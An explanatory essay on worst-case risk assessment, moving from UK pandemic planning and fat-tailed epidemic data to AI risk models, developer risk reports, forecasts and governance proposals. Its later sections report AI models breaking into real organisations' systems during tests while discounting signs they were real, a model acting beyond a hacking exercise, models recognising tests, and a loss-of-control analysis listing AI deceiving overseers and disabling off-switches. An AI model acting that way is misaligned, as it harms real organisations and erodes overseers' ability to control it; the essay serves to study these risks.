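In January 2020, officials used the influenza scenario for the new virus because they had no scenario that fit it better. Hancock later told MPs that he had asked for a worst case and received one with 820,000 deaths. The Independent reported that ministers approved it on 31 January. According to PoliticsHome, the government's scientific advisers wrote that the worst case for the new virus resembled an influenza pandemic with no vaccine or specific treatment.

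Some critics think extreme scenarios have had too much influence. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but the official British toll was 457. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response, warned in 2010 that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. When ministers announced a second lockdown in England on 31 October 2020, government scientists presented a chart that included a scenario with about 4,000 deaths a day. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of evidence-based medicine, objected that the scenario was out of date and that newer forecasts were much lower.

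Others think the worst case had too little influence early on. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government acted slowly because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was. In a later report, Hallett found that all four British governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected. She cited evidence, described in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, or 48% of the total. That estimate depends on modelling, which many critics of lockdown also distrust.

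Both complaints can be right because they concern different months. In February the worst case was a fair description of what an uncontrolled epidemic might do, and waiting to learn its probability wasted time. By October there was much more data, and an outdated scenario could mislead people about what was likely. Ministers given a single worst case can dismiss it as improbable or treat it as a forecast. Seeing several scenarios, with the assumptions behind each, would have made both mistakes harder to make.

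### How large pandemics can get

In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb analysed 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years, each with at least 1,000 deaths. They found a tail index below 1, which implies an infinite average death toll. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average must be finite, but a few enormous epidemics would still dominate it.

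Marco Marani and colleagues reached a similar result in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They measured the intensity of epidemics since 1600 as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. The chance of exceeding a given intensity fell as a power of intensity, with an exponent of about 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold step up therefore adds roughly twice as much to the expected loss as the step before. They also calculated that extreme epidemics could become up to three times as likely in the coming decades if new diseases pass from animals to people increasingly often.

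Hallett's list of 11 major outbreaks since 1889 fits this pattern. The outbreaks killed about 117 million people, and about 96% of those deaths came from the 1918 influenza and two diseases other than influenza, AIDS and Covid-19.

Álvaro Corral (2021) reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found that a lognormal curve explained the data as well as a power law did. The lognormal's tail eventually falls faster than any power law's, but the data cannot show which curve is right, as with Weitzman's two climate curves.

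Death tolls from ancient and medieval plagues are also rough guesses, and chroniclers probably failed to record many small outbreaks. Cirillo and Taleb varied the death tolls and removed some of the epidemics, and the tail stayed fat. But these checks cannot show whether plagues from before antibiotics and vaccines are a good guide to the next pandemic. Modern medicine may make the tail thinner, while air travel and larger cities may make it fatter.

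Even if the tail is as fat as these studies suggest, that finding would not have exposed the gap in Britain's plans. Covid-19 killed fewer people than the influenza scenario allowed for, and a curve of death tolls does not show whether contact tracing would work against the next disease. The statistics are more relevant to pandemics that would kill more than 820,000 people. If a disease as deadly as SARS, which killed about 10% of its patients, infected half of Britain, more than 3 million people would die. Hallett wants the government to consider responses to diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% of patients or more.

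### What has changed since

The 2022 risk assessment replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario. Hallett welcomed this but called it a work in progress, because the government had not clearly explained how its scenarios would represent the full range of possibilities. Officials had broadened the type of disease without raising the severity. In the public version, the 2023 National Risk Register, the worst case is still a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill and kills 2.5% of those who fall ill, or about 840,000 people.

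The UK Government has since admitted that it was not as prepared as it should have been for Covid-19. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, which ministers described in a statement to UK Parliament (2025) as the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department took part, and the scenario featured a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants spent one day each on the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation, so they could practise trying to stop it, unlike in Cygnus.

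Pegasus still used only one disease. According to the text on Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers expected its lessons to apply to others. Their predecessors had believed the same about influenza. Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* records that ministers planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026 and promised a report for the winter.

In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. Its plans for England, set out the same day (UK Government, 2026), come closer to what Hallett asked for. Officials are to prepare separate responses for the five main ways diseases spread, including through insects and contaminated food or water, and to build testing that can expand to the whole population if necessary. The government is spending about £1 billion on health protection over the current budget period. By comparison,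 Hallett cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the government more than £376 billion.

This fills most of the gap that Covid-19 exposed, at least on paper. It is less clear that the government has planned for a much deadlier pandemic. None of the strategy's 15 outcomes specifies a death rate to prepare for or mentions engineered pathogens. The 2020 risk register grouped biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, separately from pandemics. A contagious engineered virus, perhaps made with help from AI, would belong under both headings.

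Plans for a respiratory disease could help whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, but plans for a milder disease are harder to adapt to a severe one. Government departments are now reviewing how to keep essential services running while many workers are ill. If a disease killed 10% or 30% of its patients, many healthy workers would probably stay at home too, and hospitals, power stations and food suppliers could run short of staff long before most of the population had been infected.

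## What AI risk assessments measure and what they leave out

Companies that build the most capable AI models use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to check whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. If the model gives expert answers about growing viruses, the company knows that the model has a skill an attacker could use, but not how many people would try to use it, how many would succeed, or how many others would die.

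Analysts need a risk model to estimate those numbers: a set of causal steps from hazard to harm, each with a likelihood and a severity. Touzet and colleagues reviewed public attempts to estimate AI risk and found that most stop at measuring capabilities. They also found that analysts tend to quantify what they can measure instead of first working out which steps matter most for the harm.

Capability tests are most informative when the model fails them. If a model can't help with an attack even when testers try hard to make it, and isn't hiding its abilities, the later steps toward harm hardly matter. If it can help, the company also needs to know about attackers, victims and defences, which it cannot learn about by testing the model.

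### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the code doesn't define this phrase and that experts disagree about what it should mean.

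California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition therefore excludes harm that builds up through many separate incidents, however large the total. The law also has no higher category, so it classes an attack that kills 60 people with one that kills 60 million. The British risk register similarly made no distinctions above about 1,000 deaths, where its top level of impact began.

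Neither the code nor the Californian law sets a maximum probability for a catastrophe. Developers choose how much risk to accept and explain their choice.

### How a developer reaches a decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes long accounts of its assessments, so outsiders can follow the steps. The company first chooses which dangers to assess. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, covers three: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI systems that automate AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The three do not include cyberattacks or manipulation, although the EU code lists both.

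Anthropic then runs capability evaluations. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it had experts probe for dangerous biological knowledge and ran automated tests. It also ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task when they can use the model. The task was a virology protocol in one trial and a catastrophic biological scenario in another.

Developers usually compare such results with thresholds, and promise to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that unless someone has measured the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. A policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk, according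 to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the Mythos Preview tests.

The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, sandboxes that confine a model during tests, and systems that monitor what it does. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, restrict it or keep it for internal use. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had no plans in August to release a stronger model it called Model 2. OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

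Both the tests and the safeguards can be weaker than they look. Anthropic admitted it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every new model scores near the maximum, the developer cannot tell from the scores whether the latest one is slightly or vastly more capable.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run the filters on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. An analyst who estimated the risk from those conversations by multiplying the chance of a dangerous request by the chance that the filter misses it would have been wrong, however carefully Anthropic had measured the filter's accuracy.

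### From attack steps to expected damage

Murray and colleagues, some of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, went beyond capability scores and built nine models of how criminals and governments might use AI in cyberattacks. The scenarios range from amateur phishing, through data theft and ransomware, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a leading state. They estimate the yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying four factors. The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

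| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 2.4% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $207 million |

In this example, AI raises each factor by only 20%, but the expected damage doubles. Small increases also compound within the chance of success. Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to break an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and stealing passwords, and they assume that the attacker must succeed at every step. If an attack has six steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the whole attack becomes about three times as likely to succeed.

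The researchers first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, using police and industry data, past cases and expert advice. Then they ask how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve problems of a given difficulty. They measure difficulty with two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, which they rank by how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for the model to find, exploit or repair.

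There are no data on how solving a test problem translates into successful crimes, so experts have to estimate it. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and a level of confidence for every combination of factor and test problem. This required about 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered again. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty, and another gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

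A computer draws random values from each expert's estimates thousands of times and combines them into a range of yearly damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI available in 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Where the cyber models lose the tail

Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had often happened before and removed those they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This is sensible for estimating ordinary crime, but an AI system that gave amateurs the skills of a professional team would make such attacks realistic. Two pairs of scenarios partly address this by testing whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets. The models also include only economic damage, so their totals exclude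 deaths in a hospital whose computers fail.

For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a probability curve with a fixed lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If the lowest value is $1 million and the most likely is $2 million, raising the highest value from $20 million to $200 million lifts the mean from $4.8 million to $34.8 million. The expected damage depends heavily on the worst outcome the expert considers possible, where data are scarcest. The curve also gives zero probability to any damage above b, cutting off the tail much as the fixed limits in the climate-economic model PAGE do.

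Collecting thousands of estimates from people would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. For the ransomware scenario, they could compare its estimates with those of human experts. The estimated probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large, and its distribution had a heavier tail. Nobody knows which group is more accurate, but eight of the nine scenarios relied on the simulated experts, which may have removed much of the tail.

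The benchmarks also limit the range of AI capability that the models cover. The highest level is a system that can reliably solve the hardest problem Murray and colleagues selected. Any system beyond that level gets the same damage estimate, even if it can do far more.

### Why cyber risk came first

Cyberattacks happen every day, insurers and police record some of the losses, and analysts can express most of the harm in money. Analysts also have MITRE ATT&CK, a shared list of attack steps, and benchmarks that resemble some of them. Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent list exists for weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

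The evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks is patchy. Records of software flaws usually don't show whether AI helped an attacker, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As more criminals use AI, analysts will find it harder to work out what attacks would look like without it.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that analysts have to rely more on expert judgement when dangers are less familiar. It cites the use of such judgement in nuclear regulation, but experts on loss of control have nothing like a power plant's operating records.

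### What 22 experts found missing

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop in which 22 experts discussed what AI risk models still can't do. One of their concerns was that analysts can model only a few of the ways AI might cause harm, so their total probably underestimates the risk. Participants suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds.

A lower bound on risk can still help a developer choose between safeguards, because their ranking may hold even if every estimate is too low. But it cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. If an analyst adds up nine scenarios and finds a 1% chance of damage above $1 billion, the real chance is at least 1% and could be much higher. Regulators who want to enforce a limit on risk need an upper bound, which is harder to get.

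The steps in a scenario are also related, which makes its probability harder to estimate. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps and experts give the model a 50% chance of being able to do each one. The chance that it can do all five is about 3% if the abilities are independent, but 50% if the model has either all of them or none. A risk model with ten uncertain factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and experts can seldom say how strongly. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem, but can't remove it, by asking how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one succeeded and that the AI model has a particular benchmark score.

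Most risk models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, even though defenders repair weaknesses, attackers change their methods, and new AI models appear every few months. Analysts can add these changes, but each addition requires more estimates. Several participants doubted that the extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data, because it could make guesses look precise.

Nobody can check these risk models against the catastrophes they are meant to predict, since none has occurred. Researchers can test single steps, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They can also change each assumption and see whether the result changes. If it stays stable, the result doesn't depend on one guess, but the list of scenarios may still be incomplete.

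Simulated experts create another problem, because developers would be using AI systems to estimate the danger from similar systems. If a future model recognised that its answers would affect how people restrict it, it might have a reason to skew them.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk is low

Anthropic assesses misalignment risk with a written argument instead of a calculation. In August 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February.

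Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. Anthropic thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without anyone having noticed. If one were, it thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It separately covers models that misbehave only in certain situations and models that someone has deliberately sabotaged.

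Such phrases are compatible with a wide range of risks. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance of undetected misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards contain it, the chance of undetected misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 2%. With 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of ten. The risk of catastrophe should be lower, since a misaligned model would also need the ability and the opportunity to cause one.

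Another claim is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The whole argument depends on this claim, because a route to disaster that nobody listed would not appear under any other heading. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may have more hidden abilities than it believes, that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and that they may often recognise when they are being tested.

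METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

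Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it is weak, that argument can fail for a more capable model even if the new model is no more misaligned. The developer may not notice the increase in capability if its tests can no longer measure it.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

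METR had already criticised another part of Anthropic's work in May, when it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

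METR had much more access for the November review, but readers can't check most of the reasons for its conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. They discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on attacking. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real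 companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed some records, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Staff noticed the gap only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the records it searched, but four incidents in 481 million records do not give a useful accident rate, because the model had no chance to reach an outside system in most of those records.

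In February, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment very low. Nobody at the company knew about the January break-in at the time, so an analyst who relied on past incidents would have counted none.

Assessors had considered the general danger. Anthropic's August report discusses how the company confines and monitors models during tests. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would operate without permission. But much of the worry about testing was that a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. In these incidents, the models acted as if they were in a test and harmed real systems.

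In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). This rate, about one run in five, is weak evidence about ordinary use because the testers had asked the model to hack and had switched off its cyber safeguards.

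Developers switch off a model's safeguards during testing to find out what it can do at its most dangerous, but this also makes the consequences worse if something goes wrong. An assessment that considers only what might happen after release will miss harm that occurs while the developer is still deciding whether to release the model.

### Economic forecasts with and without extremes

Economists who forecast the effects of AI face a similar choice about what to include. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu published an influential low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving. He assumed that about 20% of tasks were exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by no more than 0.66%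 over the decade. He thought the true figure was probably below 0.53%, because AI would save less on harder tasks.

This estimate is out of date because its inputs came from studies of much weaker AI models, and AI has since taken on many harder tasks. Even with new data, the method could not predict a surge in scientific discovery or a catastrophe, because it only adds up savings on existing tasks.

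Some economists have built models in which growth can speed up as technology advances, because AI systems do research that leads to better AI systems. Suppose the growth rate is 2% a year today and rises in proportion to the level of technology. Technology doubles after 25 years, growth reaches 10% a year after 40, and the formula gives an infinite level of technology after 50. Nothing physical can become infinite, so some shortage, perhaps of energy or of time for experiments, must slow the process first. This kind of curve was also part of titotal's objection to the *AI 2027* forecast.

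*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what would happen to wages as AI takes over increasingly complex tasks. In the model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and AI reaches it. The outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of task complexity, and economists can't learn the shape of that tail from the easier tasks AI has already taken over.

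*The A.I. Dilemma*, by Charles Jones, weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. In its simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it is in use. Society chooses how long to use AI before stopping for good. It should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10. Jones sets today's value at about 6. The value rises as people get richer, and faster the more averse to risk they are.

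| Risk aversion, η | Years of use | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With η at 1, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. With η at 2, extra wealth soon adds little to people's welfare, so society stops using AI after less than five years. Jones also found that people would accept more risk if AI made them live longer. He assumed the 1% risk rather than forecasting it, and his model can't show whether the real risk is higher or lower. But leaving extinction out would amount to setting its risk at zero, and society would then never stop using AI.

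Official forecasters have stayed much closer to Acemoglu's method than to these models. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.3% for the year. It estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points in 2026, and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. An extra 0.8 points a year for a decade would raise world output by about 8%, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate for the United States but still far from explosive growth. A finance ministry can reasonably use such a range to plan next year's budget, but the absence of a catastrophe from the forecast doesn't mean the IMF found one unlikely.

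### The case for starting with measurable risks

Developers have good reasons to begin with dangers they can measure. Cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage a year, so better estimates could help victims now. Murray and colleagues also argue that specific numbers help experts identify exactly where they disagree, much as Cowen hoped when he asked for a model of AI catastrophe. Errors in cybercrime estimates may show up when they are compared with the next year's attacks, but an error in the estimated chance of losing control of AI would not show up until it was too late.

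The workshop participants' doubts about detailed models also support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on such estimates. An elaborate calculation of the risk of loss of control could make a guess look more reliable than it is.

Work on measurable risks can also shed light on risks that are hard to measure. Developers learned from the summer's break-ins, which happened during cyber tests, how models behave when they wrongly believe that nothing is at stake. Monitoring and secure sandboxes help protect against both criminals who misuse models and models that act on their own.

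These are good reasons to measure some risks before others, but they do not justify treating unmeasured risks as small. A developer with a damage estimate for ransomware can calculate what a safeguard against it is worth. If the developer has no such estimate for loss of control, its safety team has to make a qualitative case for its budget while colleagues can support theirs with figures.

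## How AI governance could keep unmodelled scenarios in view

A safety team that has no estimate of the damage from loss of control can try to produce one from expert judgement. Its company can also pay people to describe disasters nobody has modelled, or publish a list of what its assessment leaves out. It can accept fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the disaster is, or agree to stop when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Hardly anyone has tried these remedies on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries and from checking the reasoning behind the proposals.

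### An estimate for loss of control

In a preprint from June 2026, researchers estimated the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. They used a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw with an accident in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The lines connecting them carry barriers, such as safety audits on the left and emergency shutdown on the right. They gave each of six causes a probability of arising and each barrier a probability of failing. In their model, a cause leads to loss of control only if all two or three of its barriers fail.

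| Cause | Chance that it arises | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself out of control | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI gathers power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its overseers | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's goals become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

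The contributions add up to 12.4% before rounding. The researchers then gave every input a range instead of a single value and ran the calculation 1,000 times with random draws. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

This narrow spread mostly reflects their assumption that errors in the inputs are independent, though they took it as a sign that the result was robust. In a typical run, some inputs come out too high and others too low, and the errors cancel. If the experts are wrong in the same direction about everything, the result changes much more, from about 4% with every input at the bottom of its range to about 30% with every input at the top.

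Barriers could also fail together. An AI system that can deceive its overseers might use the same trick to defeat both monitoring and safety training. If all the barriers against a cause failed whenever the strongest one did, the total would rise to about 38%.

Many of the inputs rest on weak evidence. The researchers took them from surveys, reports and essays, and where they found no figure for a barrier, they inferred one. For the chance that an AI system escapes from a sandbox, they relied partly on informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. When they tested how much each input mattered, changing the starting probabilities of the six causes made the total range from 8.2% to 17.9%, a far larger effect than changing any group of barriers had.

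The study's severity score is even less reliable. The researchers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, and conclude that emergency measures would limit the harm in most cases even after people lose control. But their formula multiplies the severity scores by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. The scale also understates the differences between extreme outcomes. Human extinction or disempowerment scores 10 and the collapse of infrastructure scores 8, so extinction counts as only a quarter worse.

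Other people can find these problems because the researchers published every input, which is the advantage Cowen saw in written models. But a company that told its board only that the risk was 12.8%, give or take 1.5 points, would mislead it about how much anyone knows.

Analysts could ask experts for the total risk instead of calculating it from their estimates of each step. Experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. Analysts who ask only about the steps will miss this disagreement, because their diagram already determines how the steps combine. But experts who are asked only for a total may each be imagining a different disaster, so questions about the steps are useful too. Analysts who ask both kinds of question can look for the reason when the answers differ.

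Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different structures and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, and a developer could then act on the ranking. Agreement is less reassuring if every model leaves out the same scenario. The bow-tie study covers only six causes, and combining it with other studies of the same six would not account for any others.

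### What a forecasting record can show

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. A regulator deciding how much weight to give that estimate might first check how well superforecasters have predicted AI progress.

Forecasters have recently done badly at predicting AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who heard a company leader promise a result in six months, and assumed it would take six to 18, would have done fairly well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic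 to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself was more bullish than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares a survey's median answers with the year-end results.

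| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used in their models of cyberattacks. An assessor who expected AI to progress slowly toward solving Cybench's hardest puzzles would have had less time to prepare than planned.

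Superforecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the chance of catastrophe. The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful system by then, multiplied by the chance that such a system causes extinction. A forecaster could arrive at 0.38% by giving 30% to the first and about 1.3% to the second. If that forecaster raises the 30% to 90% because of recent progress, the estimate triples to about 1.1%. A forecaster who already gave 90% to powerful AI by 2100 would have almost nothing to correct, because expecting it a few years too late barely changes the chance that it arrives by 2100.

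Faster progress might also raise the second probability, since researchers would have less time to learn how to control such systems. But this is an argument about safety research, and scores on mathematics problems are not evidence for or against it. The forecasts are also not independent. If a single surge in progress caused most of the misses, a hundred wrong forecasts should count as closer to one error than to a hundred separate ones.

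For governance, the forecasting record is more useful as a guide to timing. Developers often argue that a model is safe because it cannot yet do something dangerous. If most forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress, work on a safeguard that takes two years to build should start well before they expect anyone to need it.

Forecasts are also becoming much cheaper. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A regulator could now get estimates for many questions about attacks, accidents and safeguards.

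Many questions that matter to a regulator are conditional, such as how much releasing a certain model would raise the chance of a serious cyberattack. Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, because nobody knows how far their success extends beyond ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because the company either releases the model or doesn't, and nobody can check the forecast for the other case. A forecasting system answers only the questions people put to it, so it can't cover scenarios nobody has thought of.

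### One team writes the disaster and another prices it

To find such scenarios, Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine they call dark speculation. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group with insurance underwriting experience estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to its running total, publishes it with the story, and commissions the next one.

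The agency calculates the running total by multiplying the frequency of each kind of event by its average loss and adding up the results. The total covers catastrophes that have happened and those someone has imagined, but not those nobody has thought of. Each new story reduces that last group by one.

Suppose the kinds of accident people have already seen happen once every two years and do 10 units of harm each time, which averages 5 a year. Imagined catastrophes, which have not happened yet, would occur once a century and do 2,000 units of harm, or 20 a year, bringing the total to 25. An analyst who does no organised speculation will still think of some of the imagined risk. If they catch a fifth of it, their estimate is 9, and the missing 16 comes entirely from the imagined catastrophes.

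Carpenter and colleagues derive formulas for this shortfall and for the benefit of further rounds. The benefit is largest early on, and it shrinks if other analysts would gradually have thought of the same events anyway. But the formulas measure the shortfall against the speculators' own estimate, which may be wrong. In the example, if the underwriters price the imagined catastrophes at 60 a year instead of the correct 20, their total is 65 when the true figure is 25, so they are further off than the analyst who said 9.

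Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent inflated estimates. A writer has reason to make a disaster vivid, but an underwriter who did not write it can judge it dispassionately and give it a very low frequency. If both groups share the same fear, however, an inflated estimate could push the total past a point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. The proposal warns against a rule that imposes the strictest controls just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

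The calculation also assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes the case that worried Weitzman. And it assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, although one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks.

The main precedent is the US Treasury's exercise for insurers, which was based on an imagined car bomb in Atlanta. The Treasury specified the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, the wind speed and direction, and the neighbourhoods under the plume, which stretched about 10 km to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and medical costs for workers in the area.

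The Treasury's exercise shows that a government can get companies to estimate the cost of an event that has never happened. It did not ask how likely the attack was, though, and the underwriters would have to estimate that too. The damage in the Atlanta scenario also stays in one place, so an insurer can look up which buildings it covers under the plume. It has no similar list for an engineered disease or an AI system that spreads between computers.

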